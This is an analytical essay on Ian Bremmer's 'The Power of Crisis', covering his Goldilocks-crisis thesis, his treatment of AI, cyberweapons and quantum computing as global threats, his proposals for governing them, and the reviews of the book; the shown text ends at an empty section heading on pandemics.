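# Ian Bremmer's "The Power of Crisis" and disruptive technology as a global threat

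## The argument of the book: why Bremmer thinks the world needs a crisis

In *The Power of Crisis* (Simon & Schuster, May 2022), the American political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that pandemics, climate change and disruptive technologies such as artificial intelligence threaten every country at once. He argues that fear of these threats could push rival governments to cooperate in ways that ordinary diplomacy has not achieved.

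Bremmer wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on Russia and Ukraine. In 1998 he founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and he later set up GZERO Media, a news company owned by Eurasia Group. According to *Ian Bremmer*, his senior fellow profile at the Belfer Center, he brought the craft of political risk to financial markets. Around the time the book was published, he retold its argument in an essay, a talk, a newsletter, a video and several interviews, and the versions do not always agree.

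### A world without a leader

The diagnosis predates *The Power of Crisis*. In February 2011, Bremmer and the economist Nouriel Roubini previewed a *Foreign Affairs* article on what they called a G-Zero world, a play on the G7 and the G20. Eurasia Group's press release, *Ian Bremmer and Nouriel Roubini explain why a "G-Zero World" means conflict* (2011), defines it as a world in which no country or bloc has the leverage, or the will, to drive an international agenda. Bremmer published a book on the idea the next year. Kirkus Reviews (2012) highlighted its explanation that such a world stays deadlocked because many countries are strong enough to block joint action but none can change the status quo.

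Bremmer uses a second term, geopolitical recession, to explain how things came to this. In the World Economic Forum's *We are in a geopolitical recession* (2022), an interview he gave at Davos, he compares it with an economic recession. Economies have gone into recession every seven years or so since 1945, so governments know the signs and have fiscal and monetary tools ready. Geopolitical cycles last far longer, so few people recognise the downturn when it comes, and nobody agrees on the remedy. Bremmer thinks these recessions happen because countries design institutions to fit the balance of power of the day, and the institutions don't change when the balance does. His standard example is the UN Security Council. Russia can veto any Council action on its own invasion of Ukraine, while Germany and Japan, two rich democracies that take the UN Charter seriously, have no permanent seats because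 they lost the Second World War.

Bremmer has not softened this diagnosis since. In GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer's Top Risks for 2025*, he and his colleague Cliff Kupchan name three ways out of a geopolitical recession: reforming the old institutions, building new ones, or imposing new rules by force. In his 2022 interviews, Bremmer had talked about reform and rebuilding, but by 2025 he and Kupchan thought the system's challengers were putting their effort into force. GZERO Media's year-end retrospective, *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025), counted "G-Zero wins" among the forecasts that had come true, mainly because of the United States under Donald Trump. In Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026), he said the United States was unwinding its own global order.

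### A plan that events overtook

Bremmer first meant to write about US-China relations, climate change and disruptive technology. As GZERO Media's *The crisis we need* tells it, COVID-19 arrived a few months after he began, and Russia invaded Ukraine two years later, 48 hours before the publisher finished the final edits. The pandemic got a chapter. The rivalry with China now sits in chapter 1, among the obstacles. The war got an afterword, and Bremmer, in *From crisis to opportunity*, his launch newsletter, regretted that six more weeks would have made it a chapter. (He dates the book's going to press to 26 February there, and to 28 February in a video.)

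So the book barely covers the war, the case he cited most eagerly that spring. That arguably helps his argument a little, since he framed the thesis before the war and did not pick the war to fit it. But he also passed judgment on the war within three months of its start.

### Why fear, and how much of it

Bremmer thinks the world needs global institutions and should replace outdated ones, just as someone with an old car buys another rather than walking everywhere. Ordinary politics seldom brings about such replacements. At Davos, he said with regret that people are busy with their own lives. Those who benefit from an old arrangement can also block changes to it. Russia, for example, can block any amendment to the UN Charter, because all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify it.

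The underlying difficulty is what political scientists call a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to leave the effort to others. Governments wait for one another to act because one that gives away vaccines or closes its coal plants bears the cost at home, while the benefit spreads to countries that paid nothing.

Bremmer's answer to this is fear. A danger that everyone feels makes waiting look harmful, and it lets politicians ask for sacrifices that voters would otherwise punish them for. His main precedent is the Second World War, which led to the creation of the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Yet many shocks have had no such effect. In *Transforming the World through Crises*, an essay for the journal *Horizons* based on the book, Bremmer (2022) lists the 2008 financial crisis, the Arab Spring, the migration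 into Europe of 2015 and 2016, Brexit and the rise of populism, and finds that none of them created a new sense of purpose.

Bremmer therefore argues that the world needs what he calls a "Goldilocks crisis", one large enough to force leaders to change institutions but not so large that it cripples their ability to respond. At Davos he compared this to the psychology of "flow", in which people coast when they have no challenge, curl up in a ball when the challenge is overwhelming, and do good work in between. The crack cocaine crisis in the United States in the 1980s was too small. It ruined the lives of poor black Americans, but politicians expressed outrage and changed nothing. In a talk to the Next Big Idea Club, Bremmer used the First World War as an example of a crisis that is too big, in which "everything comes crashing down".

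The crack example shows that "size" depends on how far the harm reaches people with the power to act, and has little to do with the number of victims. Bremmer made the same point about climate change, which twenty years earlier had hurt the Maldives and Bangladesh but had not seemed urgent to the average member of the global elite.

The Second World War fits the definition badly, though. Bremmer called that period a geopolitical depression, but GZERO Media's *Is this crisis big enough?*, a blurb for the book, presents the war as the model of a crisis destructive enough to force a common response.

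### Reagan, Gorbachev and the aliens

Bremmer begins the book with a story about a shared enemy. In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met for the first time, in Geneva. At one point they withdrew with only their interpreters. As Bremmer retold it at Davos, Reagan asked whether the Soviets would come to America's defence if aliens invaded. Gorbachev said of course, and Reagan promised the same. Bremmer believes the exchange created some trust and contributed to the arms control agreements that followed. He argues that the aliens have now arrived and "the aliens are us".

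This version comes from Gorbachev, who told it in a 2009 interview alongside the former secretary of state George Shultz, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*. Records from the 1980s give a looser account. In the U.S. State Department's *Impromptu Toasts by the Two Principals* (1985), a memorandum of a dinner during the summit, Reagan remarks that if people learned of hostile aliens approaching on Halley's Comet, the news would unite all the peoples of the world. About two weeks later he told pupils at a Maryland high school that he had put a similar thought to Gorbachev in private, but the transcript at the Reagan Library (1985) records no question to Gorbachev and no reply from him. In *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*, an address to a peace forum in Moscow, Gorbachev (1987) mentioned Reagan's idea and declined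 to dispute it, but said it might be premature to worry about such an invasion and returned to nuclear weapons.

Bremmer was therefore wrong to say at Davos that the story stayed hidden for decades, since Reagan made the remark public within weeks. The mutual promise, which is the part that matters for the book, comes only from one man's recollection 24 years later, and nothing in the three contemporary documents ties it to any arms agreement. The story is a charming illustration, but the real danger of the time, which Bremmer discusses elsewhere, is better evidence for his argument. Washington and Moscow were trying to defeat each other, but they still limited the spread of nuclear weapons because a direct war would have destroyed both.

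### The two collisions

Fear is useful only if somebody can respond to it. Chapter 1 of *The Power of Crisis* describes two collisions that could prevent a response, one among Americans and one between the United States and China.

His evidence on the American side is mostly polling. In a Pew survey of October 2019, 73 percent of Americans said voters of the two parties disagreed even about basic facts. In a YouGov poll of February 2021, 41 percent of Democrats saw Republicans as enemies rather than political opponents, and 57 percent of Republicans said the same of Democrats. Bremmer traces the hostility to corporate influence over government, the cost of elections (about $14 billion in 2020), inequality, media that sell anger, and racism. He also doubts that foreigners can look to America for solutions while tens of millions of Americans regard tens of millions of others as violent radicals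 or fascists. The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang quotes this passage at length in a blog post also titled *The Power of Crisis*.

His remedies include lifelong education, ranked-choice voting, liability for social media companies that publish disinformation, and local trials of a basic income. He does not expect most lawmakers to support them, and puts his hopes in states and cities. He also warns that the pandemic stimulus worked so well that people will think the crisis is over, and that this sense of normality is now the biggest obstacle to change. This bears on his whole thesis, because a good emergency response can reduce the fear that reform depends on.

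Bremmer sees no trust between the United States and China and expects none soon, and both governments treat their differences as irreconcilable. But he also sees a mutual dependence that neither side likes to admit: American stores want inexpensive Chinese goods, American universities want Chinese students who pay full fees, and China wants to keep selling the goods and sending the students. In PBS's *NATO Expansion and the Opportunity for American Unity* (2022), the interviewer asked whether he would have President Biden call Xi Jinping and perhaps offer a summit, and Bremmer answered "100 percent".

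### Which crises are the right size

Bremmer sorts his cases most plainly in his Next Big Idea Club talk, also titled *The Power of Crisis*. He says the COVID-19 crisis looked promising for a few months. Americans idolised Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, and Congress spent enormous sums on ordinary households. Then vaccines came so fast that the United States and Europe stopped paying attention, and in an election year the disease became another partisan fight. In China, early lockdowns had worked, so the country's leaders grew complacent, left many old people unvaccinated and kept out the better Western vaccines.

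In the essay, Bremmer credits the pandemic with some successes: COVAX, the scheme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries; emergency finance through the IMF; and above all the European Union's recovery package, which its rich members paid for to help the poorer ones. But he concludes that the crisis was too small. The disease had killed at least 15 million people by the newsletter's count, so his conclusion makes sense only if size means how frightened the powerful were, and for how long.

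Bremmer considers the invasion of Ukraine a crisis of about the right size, at least for the West. It demanded real sacrifice but was not a third world war. In the video he released on the eve of publication, he gives two further reasons for his view, and they seem to matter more than size. Nearly everyone in the rich democracies agreed on who was at fault, and each month of war confirmed what they already believed. During COVID-19, people agreed at the start and divided later. As results of the invasion, he points to Finland and Sweden moving to join NATO, Germany promising to double its defence spending, and the House of Representatives voting 424 to 8 to suspend normal trade relations with Russia and Belarus.

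Bremmer's accounts of the war differ. He calls it a Goldilocks crisis in both the talk and the essay, but according to GZERO Media's summary, he warns that neither the pandemic nor the war is big enough. The essay probably explains the difference. A few paragraphs after calling the war a Goldilocks crisis, Bremmer adds that it will not resolve the wider failure to solve common problems, which "will require something bigger". On this reading, the war was large enough to repair the Western alliance but too small to fix that wider failure. The position is coherent, but it means that his best example shows allies uniting against a rival, while in the book he promises that rivals will work together.

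Climate change is the case that "should give us the most hope", according to the essay, because its disasters reach every region. Bremmer says it took decades to become a Goldilocks crisis, and did so because governments came to agree on the facts through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for them. By his account, 195 countries accept that the planet is warming and that people are the cause. Investment followed, solar power became cheaper than coal, and he expects most of the world's energy to come from sources other than fossil fuels within a generation. He is more confident in the talk than in the newsletter. In the talk, he says that everyone agrees on the basic science and that climate "fake news" is over. In the newsletter, he writes that American politicians still cannot agree on how seriously to take the problem, that the large emitters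 cannot agree on how to share the sacrifices, and that climate change only "might turn out to be" the crisis the world needs.

About disruptive technology he was openly unsure.

### Cooperation without friendship

Bremmer thinks cooperation requires less than the Reagan story might suggest. In the essay, he writes that decision-makers do not need to like one another, share political and economic values, or solve every problem together. Gorbachev had made a similar argument in the 1987 Moscow speech, where he said it was a mistake to demand trust before working together, because trust comes from the work.

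Bremmer also looks to the European Union, companies, scientists and ordinary citizens to act without waiting for Washington and Beijing. He expects partisan infighting to hamper the United States and mutual suspicion to limit what it can do with China. His examples again concern climate. The EU tied its pandemic recovery money to climate standards. When Trump took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, most governors and many mayors and chief executives kept to their targets. Banks left thermal coal because they no longer expected to make money from it. China has put more into solar, nuclear and battery technology than any other country, and Bremmer acknowledges that it did so to cut its own pollution and to win a future market.

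This is good news for the climate, but it supports Bremmer's thesis less than he suggests. A country that builds solar panels because they are profitable has no collective action problem to overcome, and it would build them without any shared fear. Cooperation is harder when there are costs that nobody wants to bear alone, and it is difficult to leave the two big powers out of sharing them. Bremmer seems to know this, since at Davos he called the Chinese "absolutely indispensable" to every solution he had just described.

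## The third threat: what the book says about AI and other disruptive technologies

In *The Power of Crisis*, Bremmer calls "the unchecked introduction of profoundly disruptive technologies" the greatest threat to our species. Axios' *New Ian Bremmer book unpacks globe's "biggest risk of all"* (2022) quotes his claim that the speed of technological change is the biggest risk of all. He includes AI, autonomous weapons, cyberweapons, biotechnology and quantum computing, and groups them together because they all spread faster than governments can study them.

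Bremmer also thinks this threat is the hardest to see. In a May 2022 podcast interview for CAFE, the former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara told him that people had lived through the pandemic and could follow climate change in degrees, but that disruptive technology sounded to them like "big tech words". Bremmer agreed, but said it was the fastest-moving of the three threats and "in many ways the most existential", and that nothing else made him worry as much about a third world war.

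In the book, Bremmer says AI's greatest risk is that one country gains "an insurmountable lead" over its rivals. He explained this with the example of Facebook, which dominates social media and so sees every new competitor early and can buy it, promote it or kill it. A government with that position in AI could do the same to other countries. Bremmer says little about AI escaping human control. He did mention to Bharara a general AI that learns from itself and within days surpasses human understanding, but his concern was still rivalry between countries. He concluded that nobody should link such a system to national security, because the other great power would feel forced to act.

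The worry about controlling AI was not new. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022), published a few months after the book, gives a section to AI systems whose goals do not match human values and reports that some researchers consider such systems a catastrophic risk.

### Untested algorithms

Bremmer's main complaint about AI in 2022 was that companies release it to the public without the trials a drug must pass. Even in the pandemic, doctors wanted to know whether a new drug worked, how long it protected people and what side effects it had. But when companies write algorithms that determine what people read, buy and believe, "no testing is done at all", Bremmer says in his *Horizons* essay. He told Bharara that nature and nurture used to form a child's personality, and that now it is "nature, nurture, and algorithm".

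Social media companies do test their feeds, constantly trying out different versions on users and keeping the one that holds attention best. Trager cites press reports that Facebook knowingly used algorithms that promoted content that provoked anger, because these did most to protect its market share. But no outside body can check the results for harm and refuse approval.

Such a body would also need to know what to measure. In a vaccine trial, researchers count infections. When Bharara asked for an equivalent measure for technology, Bremmer offered indirect signs, such as belief in conspiracy theories, political polarisation, depression and addictive behaviour, all of which have other causes. He still ranked technology above economic inequality and conflicts over race and culture as a reason for the decay of American institutions, but gave no method for separating the effects of the three.

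The essay treats jobs more briefly. Bremmer cites a 2019 study by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for the claim that workers who hold advanced degrees face nearly four times the exposure to "AI displacement" of workers whose education ended with high school. The study measured only how much the wording of AI patents overlapped with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. A high score means that AI could do or change part of a job, not necessarily that anyone will lose it.

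Bremmer also expects AI to make it harder to tell what is true. In the first chapter, he blames a business model that uses outrage to hold attention and earn advertising money. As a result, he argues, bots spread disinformation and readers get used to being shocked. By June 2022 he was also warning about deepfakes, imitations that nobody can distinguish from a real person.

Bremmer's discussion of surveillance is mainly about China. Most Chinese people are online, expect no privacy and keep their data on a few large apps. Companies can profit from that data, and the government can use it to keep order. Bremmer thinks this weakens the old expectation that a growing middle class would force an authoritarian government to open up. GZERO Media's *The case for a global tech policeman* gives the example of Beijing using facial recognition and big data to help repress Muslims in Xinjiang.

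### Weapons that spread

In the essay, Bremmer describes a future in which armies fight with "buttons that push themselves", meaning weapons that calculate how and when to strike without human oversight. He is mostly concerned about who will own them. He reminded Bharara that a small drone once came within about six metres of the German chancellor Angela Merkel and took her picture, and said that she would be dead if it had carried a weapon.

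Trager gives three further reasons to worry. An army that doesn't need a human operator for each weapon can build them in great numbers and send them out in swarms. Designers will also make these weapons unpredictable in order to beat an opponent, which makes them unpredictable to their own side too. And a country that cannot tell who attacked it may hit back at the wrong party.

In his launch newsletter, Bremmer says that cyberweapons are less destructive than nuclear weapons but much more likely to be used, and that attackers use them every day. They cost far less than a nuclear arsenal, so small states and private groups can get them. They are also harder to deter, because deterrence requires the victim to be able to identify and punish the attacker.

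Two of the stories Bremmer told Bharara complicate this. When the Islamic State captured Mosul, it got almost a billion dollars in cash, and Bremmer would have expected it to spend some of that on hacking. As he remembered it, the most the group managed was to fake some websites, including one for Mercedes-Benz, and collect the advertising revenue. He thought the group had enough money but lacked people who could code, and he expected that to change in five to ten years.

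The other story is about the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. President Biden told Vladimir Putin that such attacks were a red line, and by Bremmer's account the Russians shut down their criminal gangs. Deterrence worked, at least for a while, because a government had power over the gangs and Washington knew which government it was.

### Quantum computing and the first strike

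Bremmer's most detailed scenario for a world war involves quantum computing. Much of today's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Any computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but no ordinary computer can recover the primes from a large enough product in any useful time. A powerful quantum computer could do so, which would expose everything from bank accounts to nuclear war plans, according to GZERO Media's *Why quantum computing could be a geopolitical time bomb*.

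Suppose American intelligence learns that China is about to build such a machine, which would soon let it read every American secret while keeping its own safe. If Washington waits, it may be at a permanent disadvantage, which it might prevent by attacking first. Beijing would reason the same way if the Americans were ahead, and each side knows this about the other. Bremmer writes that even the threat of a breakthrough could set off a third world war.

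Bharara asked why the two powers would not stay level, as they more or less did with nuclear weapons. Bremmer replied that a five-year lead in missiles doesn't change the nuclear balance, whereas a country six months behind in quantum computing might never catch up. He added that companies had stopped publishing their quantum research, so neither side could tell how far ahead the other was.

This is a problem of pre-emption, and it depends on three assumptions: that one side gains a sudden and decisive lead, that the other side learns of the lead too late to prepare, and that the other side has no defence.

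The last of these is the weakest. Bremmer goes too far when he writes that a quantum computing breakthrough would leave every other country "defenseless", because a state that fears for its codes can change them. Quantum computers threaten the methods that strangers use to agree on a secret key over an open line, but ciphers in which both sides already share a long key should survive. The US standards agency NIST began a public search for replacements for the vulnerable methods in 2016 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024. In May 2022, the month the book came out, President Biden signed a memorandum that told federal agencies to plan the move, with 2035 as the target.

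The move is slow, though, and it cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied. According to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, it makes sense for a state to collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once the machines exist. The resulting intelligence loss could be very large, but states have suffered large losses before without starting a war over them.

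The assumption about warning is odder, because a state that could break its rivals' codes would want to hide the fact. NDU Press compares this with the Allies' silence after the Second World War. Rivals who don't know about the breakthrough have no reason to strike, and those who learn of it years ahead have time to change their codes. A first strike becomes tempting only if a government finds out too late to change its codes but before its rival can break them.

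Bremmer himself told Bharara that the quantum computers of 2022 were still "pretty basic" in what they could do. To gain a sudden lead, a rival would have to advance a long way from there, unnoticed, before it could break every code. Secret programmes may, however, be further along than public ones.

Bremmer says little about the risks and limits of the strike itself. The target would be a nuclear power, and the attacker would destroy machines but not the knowledge of how to build them. He softened the scenario later in 2022, on The Jordan Harbinger Show. He said that quantum computers are expensive and that only a few American and Chinese organisations can develop them. These organisations all know the danger, so one can hope they will prevent a sudden breakout. He now thought cyberweapons, humanlike bots and armed drones were "more dangerous, frankly", because so many people would soon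 have them. This seems the better judgement, but weapons held by many people are a harder problem than a rivalry between two governments, which can at least negotiate with each other.

### Agreeing on the danger

Bremmer offers four remedies that are somewhat at odds with each other. One of them, a World Data Organization, is an idea that predates the book. Bremmer modelled it on the World Trade Organization in *Why we need a World Data Organization. Now*. A secretariat would help members write common rules on AI, privacy, intellectual property and citizens' rights, and an enforcement mechanism would settle their disputes. The United States, Europe and Japan would join first. China would stay outside until it wanted access to Western consumers enough to accept the rules.

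GZERO Media, Bremmer's own company, saw two difficulties with the proposed organisation. Western governments disagree about how to weigh Silicon Valley's profits against people's privacy. They had also used trade membership to coax China before, and it accepted market forces up to a point, but its politics did not become more liberal. But leaving China out could deepen the split that the organisation is supposed to prevent. It would also be a problem for the book's thesis, because the organisation would then be an alliance against a rival, like the Western response to the war in Ukraine.

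The proposed panel fits the thesis better. In the older article it was something "the West" needed, but by 2022 Bremmer wanted all countries on it. In a podcast interview that September, he described a body like the IPCC, either for AI alone or for disruptive technologies in general. Its members would work out which dangerous technologies exist, how close each is to becoming a serious threat, who has them and who might get them. He thought it could be set up within two to three years, and the UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI.

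Bremmer uses climate change to explain why he would start with a panel that has no power to stop anything. He argues that once governments agree on what the problem is, they need not coordinate their solutions. When China invests heavily in solar power, an American official who cares nothing about the climate fears that China will dominate the energy market and wants to invest as well. Emissions fall without a deal, and "the competition turns out to be virtuous". Similarly, he says, if a married couple agree on what is troubling their children, whatever either of them does will help, even if they don't discuss it.

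But this works only because a solar panel helps everyone, whoever builds it. Agreement about a danger helps when rivals race to build a defence, such as new encryption, but it may make things worse when they race to build a weapon. If an expert panel announced that code-breaking quantum computers were three years away, Washington and Beijing would probably both spend more on building them.

The facts would also be harder to establish. Anyone can measure the carbon in the air, but a technology panel would have to ask companies and defence ministries for information they have good reasons to hide, as Bremmer's account of quantum research shows.

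Separate groups for each danger would follow the panel. In his Next Big Idea Club talk, Bremmer imagines one for weapons and space, one for bioweapons and one for offensive cyber capabilities. Some would consist mostly of governments, while others would also include private companies. Trager agrees that each technology needs its own treatment, but he also wants permanent international bodies to watch for the next one. He expects dangerous inventions to keep coming and thinks governments lose too much time when they start over with each.

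Bremmer wants technology companies included in the discussions because he thinks they already govern the digital world. He calls this world "technopolar", meaning that large technology companies hold some of the power that states used to hold. In the book, as Axios quotes it, he says no other non-state actors have come close to their geopolitical influence. In the essay he adds that the companies are increasingly responsible for detecting and defending against cyberattacks, and for spotting disinformation. The war in Ukraine gave him some support. Russian cyberattacks had a weak effect, and one explanation he passed on to Bharara was that large technology companies had helped to detect and block them.

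It is less clear how the same companies could be trusted to restrain themselves. Bremmer accuses them of injecting untested products into "the public bloodstream", and nobody would ask drug makers to approve their own drugs. He does look to the European Union as a counterweight, since companies must follow its privacy rules to sell in its large market.

### The nuclear precedent

All these proposals draw on the example of nuclear weapons. When Bremmer was in high school, his school gave up a day of classes to discuss *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and he had nightmares for months. He argues that this kind of fear made arms control possible between two enemies. Arms control has a good record. In the early 1960s, according to Trager, President Kennedy warned of a great increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade, but today there are nine.

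Only a few states have owned nuclear weapons, and inspectors can count missiles. Private companies, by contrast, develop much of the new technology, and software costs almost nothing to copy. Bremmer told Harbinger that a missile blows up and is hard to recreate, but malware leaves tracks, so the victim or a thief can study and reuse it. His examples included NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that drew on stolen American spyware.

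Trager's discussion of autonomous weapons shows where control might still work. The software is easy to copy, but a swarm needs so much hardware that perhaps only large organisations can afford it. He therefore suggests something close to the nuclear bargain, in which a few powers would keep the weapons, police their spread, and offer security guarantees to countries that do without them. He doubts that the strongest states would accept a full ban, because arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

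In the talk, Bremmer said there had been "literally no international effort" to limit the spread of the new technologies. He was wrong about two of the technologies he listed, bioweapons and autonomous weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. It has no monitoring system, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale, but Trager thinks it still did some good, since states no longer boast of such weapons and scientists cannot admit to working on them. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for eight years when they met in December 2021. They found almost no common ground at that meeting and barely agreed on ten more days of talks.

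Bremmer repeated the claim in other forms. He said in *In conversation*, a June 2022 interview, that the world did not have "the beginnings of architecture" to stop these technologies from spreading. Efforts did exist but were weak, and saying so would have helped his case. Governments knew about autonomous weapons and had a forum for discussing them, and most countries favoured rules, but they still made no progress. By his own theory, they lacked a crisis frightening enough to make them act.

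### A danger with no middle size

Under the heading "Disruptive technology is (hopefully) a Goldilocks crisis" in his talk, Bremmer admits that he doesn't know whether it is one. He said that September that disruptive technology was the only crisis in the book that was not yet obvious to every reader. In the newsletter he worried about the opposite, that it might become "too big to handle".

These two doubts are more closely connected than he suggests. A Goldilocks crisis has to frighten leaders while they can still act. Climate change had decades to grow to that size, but a fast technology may not. It may look too small to bother with until shortly before it is too large to control. Bremmer told Bharara that the world was more likely to agree on rules after its "first crisis", but he also said it needed them before terrorists and rogue states had the weapons.

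How bad this is depends on the technology. Drones and cyberweapons can do limited harm. If an unmarked drone killed a head of government, or a large city lost power for a week, it would be terrible, but governments could still meet and agree on rules. Even so, people may get used to small attacks, as they have to daily hacking. In Bremmer's quantum scenario, there would be few visible signs before the breakthrough, and war might follow. His self-improving AI scenario would leave a few days to respond. For these two dangers, something else would have to frighten governments into acting, perhaps a smaller accident with a related machine. Bremmer does not suggest what it might be in any of his 2022 interviews.

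## What reviewers said, and how the claims on pandemics, Ukraine and climate have held up

Most reviewers of *The Power of Crisis* accepted Bremmer's account of the dangers but doubted that governments would follow his advice. Kirkus Reviews praised the clear, concise prose and recommended the climate chapter as an excellent introduction for newcomers. It found his reforms sensible but unlikely, because they depend on governments that act, citizens who accept sacrifices and opponents who tolerate one another, all of which it considered scarce.

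The reviewer for Publishers Weekly, a book trade magazine, particularly liked the book's history. Bremmer draws on the Marshall Plan, under which the United States paid to rebuild western Europe after 1945. He proposes a green version, with many countries investing in renewable energy and jobs, and a global agreement to resettle people who lose their homes to climate change. The reviewer found the route to consensus on these proposals "hazy".

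In a *Financial Times* review excerpted on the review aggregator Book Marks, Gideon Rachman calls the section on quantum computing compelling and perhaps the most original part of the book. He also writes that it would be nice to believe Bremmer, who thinks crises can lead to cooperation.

Maheen Riaz (2025), a graduate student at the University of Karachi, reviewed the book for the university's *Journal of European Studies*. She admired how Bremmer connects his crises, such as how climate change leads to migration and food shortages. But she found some of his proposals close to utopian, because they assume that Washington and Beijing are willing to cooperate. She also thought he framed his solutions around Western institutions and values, and paid too little attention to the countries that suffer most from pandemics and climate change.

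In his launch newsletter, Bremmer promised readers "a genuinely optimistic story about the future". A year later, in May 2023, an interviewer for The Hub, a Canadian outlet, asked him about the book's optimism. He said the book was hopeful, but he wasn't sure it was optimistic or that his plan would work.

### The hostile review

The reviewer for The New Republic disliked nearly everything about the book, starting with its author's record. In January 2000 Bremmer and the Russian reformer Boris Nemtsov wrote that Russia could do considerably worse than Vladimir Putin. Nemtsov later became a critic of Putin, and a gunman killed him near the Kremlin in 2015. The reviewer admits it would be unfair to make too much of this, and spends longer on Brazil. In January 2019 Bremmer said President Jair Bolsonaro posed no risk to the country's institutions. As reassurance he cited Sergio Moro, whom he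 described as a supreme court justice who had impeached former president Lula. Moro never sat on that court, and nobody impeached Lula. In 2025 Brazil's supreme court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup.

These errors have little to do with whether crises produce cooperation, but they are a good reason to check Bremmer's more confident statements.

The reviewer also complains that Bremmer doesn't work out the details of his proposals. He wants an international force, modelled on UN peacekeepers, to prevent deforestation, but doesn't explain whose laws it would enforce or what would happen if a country refused to admit it. He suggests a public social media platform, but doesn't explain how the supporters of American public broadcasting would build it up into a rival to Facebook. His "bold prediction" is that Europe, the United States and China will work together on the common threats, but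 they already do so to some extent.

The review is unfair on one point, its claim that Bremmer fails to identify the corporations that have captured government as an obstacle to change. He lists corporate influence among the causes of American division in chapter 1, and he told The Hub that money and special interests had captured regulation. He is much vaguer about how to take that power away.

### Informing and compelling

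The New Republic's main objection is that the World Data Organization could not make the largest technology companies change their ways, just as the IPCC cannot order Shell or Exxon to go green.

This objection treats the organisation as an IPCC for data. In his earlier article, Bremmer modelled it on the World Trade Organization (WTO), with a mechanism to enforce its rules, so the objection applies better to his proposed expert panel. But an international body can enforce its rules only as long as its strongest members tolerate it. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A country that lost a dispute could then avoid a final ruling by appealing.

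Bremmer's best reply is his argument, drawn from climate change, that governments that agree on a problem will work on it even without a joint plan. On this view, the panel does not need to compel anyone, because it gives facts to bodies that can. For example, in a case brought by campaigners, a Dutch court relied on the IPCC's findings in 2021 when it ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. However, an appeals court threw out the order in 2024.

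Bremmer gives the other half of the reply in his *Horizons* essay, where he argues that technology companies must help write the rules because they already run the digital world.

The climate record shows that companies' promises are unreliable when nobody can enforce them. In his launch newsletter, Bremmer took the commitments of the world's largest financial institutions as a sign that they expected a rapid move away from fossil fuels. The biggest American banks left the main net-zero banking alliance around the start of 2025, and the alliance closed that October. BP announced in February 2025 that it would spend more on oil and gas and less on low-carbon energy. The New Republic's reviewer was right about this. Companies can give useful advice on rules, but somebody else has to be able to punish companies that break them.

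### Is there a right size?

Riaz touches on a deeper problem when she writes that crises can just as easily deepen divisions and fuel isolationism. Bremmer can account for any outcome. If governments cooperate, the crisis was the right size, and if they don't, it was too small or too big. But a crisis's size cannot explain what people did if the only way to learn its size is to see what they did. When The Hub's interviewer asked why China had obstructed investigations into the origins of COVID-19, Bremmer added that the United States had kept spare vaccines from India. He called the explanation for both "shockingly simple" and said the crisis wasn't big enough. He gave the same explanation for why most House Republicans voted against certifying the 2020 election on the evening of the Capitol riot.

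He could avoid this by defining in advance how big a crisis must be. He told The Hub that the average person, and especially the young, never felt very vulnerable to COVID-19, and pollsters can measure that fear during a crisis. But by that measure, the spring of 2020 counts against him, because much of the world was in lockdown and people were badly frightened. Scientists shared their findings and international lenders moved quickly, but about 80 governments restricted exports of masks and other medical goods, and President Trump announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO).

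The two world wars also fit Bremmer's argument badly. He uses the First World War as his example of a crisis that is too big, but the Second killed several times as many people and led to the institutions he treats as models. The First led to the League of Nations, but the US Senate kept the United States out of it. After 1945 the United States, the strongest country in the world, joined the new institutions and paid for much of the reconstruction. American support seems to have mattered more than the size of either war. Even then the cooperation had limits. The Marshall Plan united allies against a rival, creating what the Publishers Weekly review describes as a lasting anti-Communist coalition.

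Bremmer appears to contradict himself on nuclear weapons. In his Next Big Idea Club talk, he says that nuclear proliferation has so far been a Goldilocks crisis. But he told The Hub that the nuclear attack in *The Day After* was not one, because it would destroy society as we know it. Both statements can be true if fearing a catastrophe is different from suffering one. Washington and Moscow negotiated because they feared a war that never came. An expected disaster can hardly be too big to be a Goldilocks crisis, provided people believe in it and think they can still prevent it. Bremmer's argument would be stronger if he drew this distinction.

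Two international relations scholars suggested other conditions to Bremmer in GZERO Media's 2022 podcast *How crisis can help us fix broken systems*. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official who runs the think tank New America, said that leaders can use a crisis for change only if they have a suitable time frame, bring together the countries that matter and set precise goals. In her view, the 2008 financial crash met these conditions because the G20 countries had to act at once, but the pandemic didn't because it moved slowly and hit countries in different ways. Her conditions are more useful than Bremmer's because observers can judge, at least roughly, whether a crisis meets them before they know the outcome. She and Bremmer also disagree about 2008, which he lists among the shocks that created no new sense of purpose.

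Stephen Walt of Harvard said that scholars normally expect a crisis to increase state authority, as wars do, and that he was surprised how quickly this effect faded during COVID-19. He partly blamed bad luck in who was in power at the time. According to GZERO Media, he also warned that crises make strongman rule much more tempting, and that people who face too many crises at once may give up. Neither scholar offered data, so these are expert opinions. If they are right, a crisis makes change more likely but doesn't determine its direction, and the leaders in office matter a great deal.

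### Pandemics: an agreement after the fear

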